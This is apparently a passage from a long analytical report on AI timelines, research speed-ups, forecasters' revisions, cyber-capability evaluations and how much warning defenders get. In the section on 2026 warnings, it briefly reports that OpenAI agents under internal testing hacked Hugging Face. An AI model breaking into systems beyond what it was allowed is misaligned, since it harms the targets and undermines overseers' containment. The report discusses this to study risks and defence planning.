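| Labour, compared with before AI | Pace under the equal-weight model | Pace under the strict model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 100 times | 10 | 2.5 |

The two models give similar results at first and then diverge widely. A doubled pace of progress, such as METR found, would need 4 times the labour under one model and 6 times under the other. We know far too little about how much labour AI adds at Anthropic to distinguish 4 times from 6, so the present pace gives little indication of how much faster progress could become.

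Evidence about code output could help test the strict model. A commenter on Kwa's calculation pointed out that if coding had taken half of researchers' time and their other work could not speed up, sensible researchers would produce at most twice as much code. An eightfold rise would suggest either that the limit is less strict or that much of the extra code is worth little.

Even with bottlenecks, less time would remain than a forecast at the old pace suggests. In the invented example, if the pace never rose above 2.5 times its old value, four years of progress could still take as little as 19 months, only four months longer than if the pace started at twice its old value and then doubled every year. The difference is much larger for 16 years of progress, which would take at least 6.4 years with the limit, compared with 33 months without it. The bottleneck objection is therefore most reassuring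 to people who think dangerous AI is a long way off.

In a July note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham considered whether the feedback can sustain itself. Suppose each doubling of algorithms' efficiency takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, because the easy ideas have gone. If each doubling also makes research twice as fast, the next one takes 75% as long (1.5/2), and progress accelerates even with no new staff or chips. But if limited computing power means twice the labour makes research only √2 times as fast, the next doubling takes 106% as long (1.5/√2). Research is then still much faster than it would be without AI, but progress gradually slows unless the company adds people or chips.

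METR saw no evidence that bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detail. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company is closer to the strict model or the equal-weight one.

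Judgment may be a more lasting limit than chips. An AI that implements every idea quickly but cannot tell which are promising will waste computing power on bad experiments. This limit would persist if Greenblatt is right that judgment improves more slowly than AI overall. METR's finding that AI still mostly assists researchers is consistent with weak judgment. If judgment improved at half the rate that Lifland and colleagues assume in their straight-line projection, a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in March to July 2028 instead of July to September 2027.

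## How forecasters revised their dates in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its dates later. In 2026 it moved them earlier three times, first in April, then slightly in August and sharply in November. Other forecasters similarly became more cautious in the months around GPT-5's release, then reversed themselves in early 2026.

| When | Forecaster | Milestone | Before | After |
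|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| August 2025 | Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research by the start of 2033 | 50% | 45% |
| December 2025 | AI Futures Project's model | Full automation of coding | | 3 to 5 years later |
| Spring 2026 | Greenblatt | Automation of AI research by the end of 2028 | 15% | a little under 30% |
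| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder (median) | late 2029 | mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder (median) | early 2032 | mid-2030 |
| July 2026 | Wiblin | Year when full automation of AI research starts to look plausible | 2029 or 2030 | 2028 |
| November 2026 | Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher (median) | about 2030 | 2027 |

### The reaction to GPT-5

GPT-5 was on trend, but many people took it for a failure. In an essay titled *GPT-5*, like Wildeford's, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, compared the reaction to the panic of January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called r1 and many people wrongly concluded that China had caught up with the United States. In August people made the opposite mistake and underestimated OpenAI, partly because the launch went badly. Users ran into usage limits, lost older models they liked, and had trouble with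 the router, the software that selects which version of GPT-5 answers a question. Many then judged GPT-5 by its fast version instead of the slower and stronger one.

According to Mowshowitz, decision makers in Washington quickly concluded that GPT-5 had failed, that AI would not get much better, and that they could stop worrying about AGI. He quotes Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy, saying that people who barely used AI were asking him what would happen now. The Financial Times cited analysts who said that Washington no longer considered AGI a risk and had turned to making American chips and models dominant worldwide.

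This evidence is only anecdotal, and Mowshowitz did not think GPT-5 had changed American policy. The administration had already struck its deal with the United Arab Emirates, and its officials had long talked about the AI race in terms of market share. GPT-5 gave them a new argument for what they were already doing. He worried more that a false impression of slow progress would keep the government from preparing for AGI.

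### Later dates in 2025

Greenblatt's revision that August was much smaller and drew on a year of data. At the start of 2025 he had thought a large increase in reinforcement learning might bring very fast progress, with a 50% horizon of about eight hours by the summer. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours on the tasks METR then used. In his post for Redwood Research, he calculated that the horizon had doubled every 135 days in 2025, against 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days historically. He thought the faster pace might be due to a single jump with o3, and expected doublings to take about 170 days over the next two years.

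At that rate, AI would reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks in about four years. Greenblatt gave only a 25% chance that it would reach that level by the start of 2028, and he expected the remaining steps to full automation of AI research to take well over another year. So he lowered his probability of full automation by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%.

His probability for the start of 2033 fell much less, from 50% to 45%, because the same data also made it safer to extend the trend for several more years. He thought there was a reasonable case for raising the 2033 figure, but the missing leap mattered more to him. Together, his two revisions raised the probability of arrival between the start of 2029 and the start of 2033 from 25% to 30%. Half of the probability he removed from the years before 2029 moved to those four years, and half moved to later years.

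In December the AI Futures Project released a model that put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. Much of the difference came from a lower estimate of how far AI would speed up AI research before it could automate coding. Lifland's personal median for TED-AI had also moved later, from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July and 2035 in November, partly because the group had corrected its earlier model.

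The press made the change look larger. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s rather than 2027. Kokotajlo had written on X that progress seemed "somewhat slower" than in *AI 2027*. He added that the group's timelines were already longer than 2027 when it published the scenario and were now "a bit longer still". The newspaper's date is closer to Lifland's median for the automated coder (early 2032) than to Kokotajlo's (late 2029). The AI Futures Project later replaced Lifland's default settings on the model's website with Kokotajlo's to reduce public confusion.

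### The reversal in early 2026

In February 2026, Greenblatt said he expected AI progress to be faster in 2026 than in 2025, after previously expecting it to be a bit slower. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both beaten his expectations, which could have been normal variation, but then Opus 4.6 beat them again. He had also seen AI agents complete software projects that would take people months or years, including a compiler for the C programming language that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. Another reason was that companies were about to train models with much more computing power.

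In his spring post for Redwood Research, he raised his probability of automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. Part of that increase comes from a change of definition. The higher figure is for what he calls parity, when a company would do better to fire all its human AI researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020. He gave perhaps 26% for full automation, when firing them would slow research by only about 5%, which is comparable to the earlier 15% estimate.

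It is also almost the same as the 25% he gave for the same date at the start of 2025, but it covers a period more than a year shorter. Spread evenly over the time remaining, his January 2025 forecast implies a chance of about 7% a year, his August 2025 forecast about 5%, and his March 2026 forecast about 10%.

Greenblatt warned that his guesses were unstable. In the week before he published them, he had moved them somewhat later just by thinking about them more. A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* pointed out that Greenblatt's median for full automation had moved by two years, even though the latest trend would bring 80% reliability on month-long tasks only about six months earlier than his post on GPT-5 had implied. Greenblatt answered that he now also expected more acceleration from AI and an earlier start to faster-than-exponential growth. The measured trend therefore explains only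 about a quarter of the change, and the rest comes from these other expectations.

The AI Futures Project's April revision can be divided similarly. According to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, the forecasters had assumed that the horizon was doubling every 5.5 months. After METR introduced its newer tasks and tested more models, Kokotajlo changed this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

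If the doubling time were constant, changing it from 5.5 months to 4 would bring a date in late 2029 forward by about a year. Cutting the required horizon to a third would bring it forward about six more months, because 1.6 fewer doublings would be needed. Together these changes roughly account for Kokotajlo's revision, although doublings can speed up in the group's model. The doubling time comes from METR's measurements, but nobody has measured the horizon an automated coder needs.

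The group also cited the revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which was earning over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies kept predicting even earlier dates, both in private and in public, which the group counted as weak evidence.

In August the group moved its dates only slightly earlier, but clarified that its forecasts now assumed AI development would go as fast as was technically feasible. Its earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, though some of the forecasters had not included slowdowns in theirs.

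Wiblin called his early 2026 review of AGI timelines perhaps the worst-timed thing he had ever published. He had set out to explain why people's timelines were getting longer, but by the time he finished, programmers were amazed by the new coding agents. In January he would have been "pretty shocked" to see fully automated AI research in 2027. By July he could imagine it, and he estimated that the year's evidence had made his date for AGI about a year earlier. Because half a year had also passed, his estimate of the time left had shrunk by about a year and a half.

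Useful agents had arrived about a year before he expected them, and AI companies' revenue had grown faster than almost anyone had anticipated. He also withdrew one of his reasons for caution. In January he had suggested that more than half of the gains in 2025 might have come from letting models use more computing power on each question, which would eventually make AI cost more than the people it replaced. Redwood Research then found that on METR's tasks, AI kept costing about 3% as much as a person. METR's horizon had risen as he expected, so it didn't change his forecast. His one reason for a later date was that AI still had trouble with messy work, and he still saw a real chance that the transition would last until the mid-2030s.

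### Forecasts that stayed later

Larger groups of forecasters still gave later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey called LEAP, whose panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that in the spring 2026 round, the panel expected AI to have a larger impact than it had predicted nine months earlier. Even so, the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

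LEAP's definition of AGI is demanding because AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The dates are also conditional on most panellists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median panellist gave an 80% chance. The experts' median of 2050 therefore implies about a 40% chance of AGI by that year (half of 80%), and without the condition their median would be later than 2050.

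Lifland and the LEAP experts disagreed by about 17 years about when similar systems would arrive. After the April update, Lifland's median for TED-AI was around mid-2033. TED-AI has to beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is at least as hard as meeting LEAP's definition, so the difference in definitions doesn't explain why LEAP's dates are so much later than the AI Futures Project's.

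Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from the public, fell between the two. In late July 2026 the median was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The weaker milestone requires one system to pass several tests, including a school mathematics exam, a video game and a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person. The stronger one adds a harder conversation test and requires the system to assemble a complicated model car, so it depends on robotics, which TED-AI does not require. LEAP's panel and Metaculus forecasters gave these dates before METR published its November report on Anthropic.

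### How accurate earlier forecasts were

Nobody can yet check a forecast of AGI in 2030, but many forecasters also predicted benchmark scores and revenue for 2025 and 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared such predictions with what happened over the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. When they promised something within six months, expecting it in 6 to 18 months would have worked well.

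Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a more favourable picture. It analyses an AI Digest survey of 421 people's predictions about 2025. In the table below, FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and Cybench is a set of cybersecurity tasks.

| Measure | Forecasters | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 40% | 40.7% |
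| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 62% | 82% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who named technology as the country's biggest problem, 2025 | AI Digest survey | 2% | 0.6% |
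| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest error was in forecasts about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026 an AI appears to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, though mathematicians may need years to confirm the solution. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would do this by the end of 2027.

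Todd attributes his errors mainly to doubting that the faster progress since 2024 would last. His forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new, faster one, but the faster one continued. He also underestimated how quickly steady progress raises benchmark scores once they leave the bottom of the scale.

Todd's article offers only limited evidence of bias. Of his five formal forecasts, three fell or looked likely to fall within his stated range, and two were much too slow. If an unbiased forecaster missed twice, both misses would be in the same direction half the time. The questions were also not independent, since the same advances in reinforcement learning raised scores in both mathematics and programming. And most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment so far.

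AI may also improve faster on benchmarks than on other measures. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that *AI 2027* greatly overestimated the length of the real research tasks AI could complete, whereas Todd calls the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts. Todd cites the *AI 2027* group's own estimate that events had moved 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario. *AI 2027* put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Naam and Todd can both be right if companies will pay a lot for AI that still fails at most long research tasks.

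The AI Digest's respondents were not typical of the public. Most had heard of the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, half expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030, and three quarters put the chance of this ending extremely badly above 10%. Those who expected such machines by 2030 were not clearly more or less accurate about 2025 than those who expected them later, so the results give little reason to prefer either group's date.

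Older records show a similar pattern on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants in a large tournament that began in 2022 underestimated language models' scores on several tests, superforecasters most of all. An analysis on the website of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes also underestimated benchmark scores, but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

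The most influential forecast of the early 2020s was probably also too late. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a median date for AGI in the 2050s, and by 2022 she had moved it to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says that most of her assumptions were correct but that her conclusion was twenty years too late. But AGI has not arrived, so the essay is comparing her forecast with newer ones, which may be too early.

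### Whether the 2025 revisions were mistakes

A forecaster can update correctly on the available evidence and still have to reverse the update months later. In his August post, Greenblatt correctly lowered his probability for the earliest dates, because he had given real weight to a leap in AI capabilities by that summer and it had not happened. Opus 4.5 was released three months later.

Even the final outcome will be only weak evidence of whether 25% or 15% was the better forecast. If AI research is fully automated by the start of 2029, that will favour the 25% forecast by only 5 to 3, and if it isn't, the 15% forecast will be favoured by 17 to 15. It is better to test the revisions by checking whether the reasons for each were right.

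Three errors made dangerous AI look further away than the evidence warranted. Greenblatt later called his estimate of AI's horizon on easily checked software tasks a clear error, and Wiblin's worry about rising costs was largely mistaken. The AI Futures Project's model gave later dates largely because the group had lowered its estimate of early research speed-ups, which METR found to be surprisingly high at Anthropic a year later.

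Greenblatt's expected doubling time of 170 days is harder to fault. It implied a horizon of about 7.5 hours when Opus 4.6 came out, within METR's wide interval for that model.

Forecasters who repeatedly underestimate benchmark scores have good reason to raise their predictions of those scores. They have less reason to bring forward their dates for AGI, because they may still be right about how much more progress AGI requires. Forecasters' AGI dates moved both ways. Lifland's became later twice in 2025 and then earlier in 2026, which looks more like overreaction, or a response to a lot of new evidence, than a steady bias towards late dates.

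The forecasters also relied on one another and on the same measurements. Greenblatt, the AI Futures Project and Wiblin all used METR's time horizon. In August 2026 Kokotajlo partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt in estimating how quickly AI's help to programmers was growing. Wiblin listed the AI Futures Project's April update among his sources. When they all revise their dates in the same direction, a reader therefore gets much less new evidence than the same number of independent forecasters would provide.

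We also hear mostly from people who have changed their minds, since a forecaster whose date stays the same has little reason to write about it. Surveys such as LEAP avoid this problem by polling a panel at regular intervals. The LEAP panel's dates for AGI remained far later than those of the people who published their reversals.

Even careful observers can misread a single release. Claude Mythos seemed to bring six months of progress in three months on Anthropic's index, but the next version returned to the old pace. In July, Wiblin suggested that Mythos had jumped ahead because it was much larger than Anthropic's earlier models, perhaps five times the size. He expected similar jumps every year or two, whenever companies trained a new largest model, and the old pace in between. He also said that two data points could not settle the question. By November METR had seen three unreleased models,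 and they pointed to a lasting acceleration.

In November, thezvi wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that he thought many forecasters were only then making updates they should have made months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI described how fast they were moving internally. He also worried that some were overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and said that a plan that works only if the crucial events happen that year is a bad plan.

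## How much warning comes before a dangerous capability

All these revisions concern arrival dates. Someone who has to protect a hospital's computers or draft a law also needs to know how much warning they will get, which can stay the same even if the arrival date moves by ten years.

### Distance divided by speed

Suppose people would recognise the first sign at capability level c₁, and AI could do serious harm at level c₂. If capability grows at an average speed v, then

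warning time = (c₂ − c₁) / v

The formula does not include the method engineers use or today's date, so the warning is equally long whether AI reaches c₁ in 2027 or 2040, as long as its capabilities are growing at the same speed.

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough check on whether incremental progress is slower. Epoch AI scores GPT-4, from March 2023, at 126.2 and OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, at 142.7, so the best score took 21 months to rise by 16.5 points. GPT-5.5 Pro passed the mark another 16.5 points above o1's score in April 2026, 16 months after o1. The second rise took five months less than the first, even though o1 was trained in a new way and the models after it mostly refined that method.

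The method still affects the warning time indirectly, because it affects how fast scores rise. Since September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year with reasoning models and 6 with other models. At those rates, a 16.5-point gain takes 14 months with reasoning models and 33 months with others. If we already know how many points remain and how fast scores are rising, knowing whether the method is new doesn't improve our estimate of the warning time.

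AI's help with research can also speed up AI progress, though perhaps less at other companies than METR found at Anthropic. Mother Jones reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had found only a small increase on a similar measure.

The speed of AI progress is hard to measure over short periods. Almost a year after GPT-4, the highest-scoring model was Claude 3 Opus, which scored only 0.3 points higher. At that rate, reaching o1's score would have taken about fifty years, but o1 reached it ten months later. Some of the apparent standstill may be measurement error, since Epoch AI's interval for GPT-4 runs from 121 to 130.

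Distance is even harder to measure because, as Lewis argued, one point on the index need not be the same improvement everywhere on the scale. For most dangers, nobody knows where c₂ is.

### Why steady growth can have a sudden effect

Steady growth in AI capability can cause a sudden change in harm if many targets have similar defences. In an invented example, AI can break into a network once its score passes the network's security level. Security levels follow a bell curve centred on 160 with a standard deviation of 5, and the AI score rises by 14 points a year.

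| | Start | 6 months | 1 year | 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's score | 150 | 157 | 164 | 171 |
| Networks it can break into | 2% | 27% | 79% | 99% |

AI improves by the same amount every six months, but about three quarters of all networks become vulnerable within one year.

Defenders can change this by improving their security. If they raise it by u points a year, AI closes the gap at v − u points a year. The change in the table takes twice as long if u is 7, and the vulnerable share stays at 2% if u is 14.

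The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that evaluates advanced models, found a similarly abrupt improvement in one of its tests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break into it. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released less than three months later, succeeded in every completed run. The two models are about six points apart on Epoch's index, which is five months of growth at the recent rate.

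Astra's improvement looked more gradual on tests with a wider range of difficulty. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, the average success rate on one set of attack scenarios rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for Astra. Astra also did better at attacking real software and hardware, but most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the hardest category.

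### Cyber capability in 2026

Cyberattacks are the best-measured danger. OpenAI rates its own models under its Preparedness Framework, which requires stronger safeguards at higher levels of capability. In the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, from late 2025, OpenAI rated that model below the High level in cybersecurity but expected rapid gains to continue.

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High for the first time. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* calls this a precaution, because the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful, calling it "our first model that hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026).

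The first Critical rating followed on 1 September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a Critical model with the right tools and access can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

The two ratings were just under seven months apart. The capabilities themselves may have arrived closer together, since the February rating could have been premature and Astra had its abilities before OpenAI finished evaluating them. The final warning was much shorter. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out a Critical rating. OpenAI confirmed the rating 25 days later and released Astra two days after that, with protections that its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger.

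AISI measures the speed of progress more directly, using a time horizon for hacking tasks. Its method resembles METR's, but it concentrates on 80% success. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes three successive findings:

- In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months.
- In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024.
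- By May, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had done far better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a one-off jump.

A tenfold increase in the horizon takes 27 months at the rate AISI estimated in November and 16 months at the rate it estimated three months later. Anyone who planned around the November estimate lost nearly a year of expected warning.

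Progress then outpaced even the faster rate. AISI puts the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. Eight hours is 4.9 doublings from there, so models would have reached it in January 2029 at the slower rate and around September 2027 at the faster one. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was solving all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacking model of its time, but starting from a horizon twice as long would make the faster rate's date less than five months earlier.

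Six tasks is a small sample, and AISI has timed human experts on only some of them. AISI also limits how much text a model can process on each task, which lowers the scores. Without this limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

AISI's forecasts were also too slow. It raised them repeatedly during 2026, but progress was still faster, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*. Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática* reports that Britain's AI minister said nobody had expected a model to pass the Zero Energy test until the following year. The test took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*.

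Five months also passed between Mythos Preview, the first model to complete AISI's earlier and easier simulation, and the release of Astra. If building a test takes as long as AI takes to become able to pass it, evaluators will often have no test hard enough to measure the newest model.

### How soon attackers can use similar models

OpenAI can restrict who uses Astra's hacking abilities, but this protects others only until someone publishes a comparable open-weight model. Anyone can download and modify such a model, and its developer cannot monitor users, block them or withdraw it.

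In July, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For open-weight models released from January to September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes this gap as preparation time for defenders. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar models without safeguards.

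If the same lag follows Astra's release, a comparable open model would arrive between January and April 2027. Peter Haigh, the deputy technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), expects one during 2027, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Defenders who started preparing at the High rating in February would have 11 to 14 months before it arrived, while those who waited for the Critical rating would have 4 to 7.

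The lag of open models behind closed ones could grow again. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the American government's testing centre, found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was significantly worse at hacking than the newest closed models. But Kimi K3 appeared only about three months after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so a lag of 4 to 7 months would produce the same result. AISI warned that its earlier measurements do not show whether open models can repeat the large jump those two models made.

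Open models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far through the simulated network, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

### The dates of new laws

Laws take longer. The last two columns of this table show how much AI's hacking horizon would grow between Astra's Critical rating and each date, at each of AISI's two estimated growth rates.

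| Date | Event | Months after the rating | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect | 4 | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
| January to April 2027 | Open models match Astra, if the lag holds | 4 to 7 | 1.4 to 1.8 times | 1.8 to 2.8 times |
| 2 December 2027 | The first of the EU's duties for high-risk AI apply | 15 | 3.7 times | 9 times |
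| From 2028 | Illinois is due to require audits | 16 or more | 4 times or more | 11 times or more |
| 2 August 2028 | The remaining EU high-risk duties apply | 23 | 7 times | 30 times |

The table compares speeds, but the laws in it have different purposes. The RAISE Act requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The EU's high-risk duties mainly concern AI in areas such as hiring and education, so they would do little about a model that can hack, even if they took effect tomorrow. The EU's separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

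According to Mother Jones, companies decide how much access outside evaluators get while audit requirements slowly take shape through state laws, agreements with the White House and negotiations in Congress. Defensive projects can also be slow. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, is building an AI-powered national cyber defence that may take five years.

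Legislators who act before the first clear sign do not depend on how much warning they get. But if they wait for a sign such as the Critical rating, and then need a year or more to pass a law and bring it into force, open models with the dangerous capability will probably arrive first.

### The case that deployment is slow

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the main reply to the argument from speed. They argue that AI affects the world when people put it to use, which takes much longer than improving a model. Someone has to turn a new method into a working product, and organisations then have to change how they operate. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Where mistakes are dangerous, regulation and caution slow adoption further.

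If they are right, the date when a capability first exists is much too early a date for the harm. Let D be the delay between a capability and its widespread use. The time to respond is then

(c₂ − c₁) / v + D

If D is ten years, it hardly matters whether the first term is 14 or 33 months. People can also intervene at every stage of deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many of the best defences against misuse lie outside the AI model, in the systems an attacker would target.

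The Zero Energy result is compatible with this view. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. Help Net Security also reports that some Windows protections were off, the network had no real users or cloud services, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI points out in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a real attacker would still have to get into the network, then avoid the people defending it or move faster than they do.

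However, the deployment delay D can be very different for attackers and defenders. A hospital may need years to replace old machines, train staff and get approval for new software, while a criminal group can download an open model and try it the same day. If attackers need two months to use a new capability and the hospital needs two years to defend against it, the hospital is exposed for 22 months. Slow deployment then makes the danger worse, because it mainly delays the defence.

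The reply is therefore strongest for harms that require many organisations to adopt AI, such as errors in medical software or widespread job losses. It is weaker for deliberate misuse, and weakest for AI that a company runs internally, where D can be zero.

### Whether the warnings of 2026 led to action

Some of the incidents in 2026 involved AI systems that companies were still using only internally. In July, agents that OpenAI was still testing hacked Hugging Face. No customer had adopted them, so slow deployment gave no protection. The harm was far from catastrophic, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a capability alone is not enough to cause a disaster.

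Slow adoption has not kept outside attackers from using AI. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. It is unclear how much AI helped in these attacks.

A second argument for optimism is that gradual progress lets people learn from small incidents before large ones happen. OpenAI did learn from the July break-in. About five weeks afterward, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the incident and Astra's possible Critical rating had made it more urgent to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training. It had already slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. The warning came early enough for OpenAI to make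 these changes before Astra's release.

OpenAI had predicted rapid gains in late 2025 and had treated a model as High five months before the July break-in, but it tightened its containment only afterwards. The early ratings led to safeguards against misuse by customers, but the danger came from the company's own tests.

Organisations outside the AI companies responded more slowly. In May, AISI urged them to invest in basic security immediately. In December, Haigh still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. He advised organisations to fix flaws within hours instead of days and to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*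 notes that he admitted none of his practical advice was new, because the necessary tools and standards already existed.

An incident is a useful warning only to those who can act on it before AI reaches the next dangerous level. The seven months between High and Critical gave OpenAI time to rewrite its internal rules after July, but a company that replaces its computers every five years did not have time to replace them, however clear the warning was. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, responded to the latest advances by promising to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. If open models continue to lag closed ones by the same amount, attackers may already have an open model as capable as Astra by then.

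## What extra time is worth for safety work

Organisations need time to act on a warning, and researchers need time to work out what those organisations should do. The last step of the hopeful argument is the assumption that if dangerous AI arrives later, researchers will use the extra time to make it safer. How much an extra year helps depends on the kind of work left to do.

### Serial and parallel research

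A safety project might have three stages that each take a year. Researchers would first work out how a deceptive AI differs internally from an honest one, then build a tool that detects the difference, and then test the tool on models they have trained to deceive. Each stage needs the results of the one before, so the project cannot finish in two years however many people join it.

Suppose a safety project takes three years. If dangerous AI would have arrived after two and a half years, an extra year lets the researchers finish. If it would have arrived after one and a half, they get further but still run out of time. If it would have arrived after five, they would have finished anyway. In general, an extra year determines whether a project that takes n years is finished only if dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived between n − 1 and n years from now.

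The forecaster in the earlier invented example gave AI a 25.5% chance of arriving within four years. If she spreads that chance evenly over the four years, there is only about a 6% chance that an extra year lets the three-year project finish when it otherwise wouldn't. An extra year is more likely to help a whole field, because a field has many projects of different lengths and the extra time will usually let some of them finish.

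Other work is parallel, meaning that people can divide it up and do the parts at the same time. Testing a model for thousands of separate weaknesses is an example. If a project needs s years of serial work and w person-years of parallel work, then N people finish it in

time = s + w/N

Suppose s is 3 years and w is 30 person-years. Solving for N gives the number of people the project needs to finish before AI arrives.

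| Time until AI arrives | People needed |
|---|---|
| 6 years | 10 |
| 5 years | 15 |
| 4 years | 30 |
| 3.5 years | 60 |
| 3.1 years | 300 |
| 3 years or less | No number is enough |

Losing a year requires five extra people if AI was six years away, but it makes the project impossible if AI was four years away. The formula also makes hiring look easier than it is, since new staff need training and there are few top candidates.

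Persuading people of new ideas is also hard to speed up by adding staff. Geologists took decades to accept plate tectonics, partly because some opponents never changed their minds and a new generation had to replace them.

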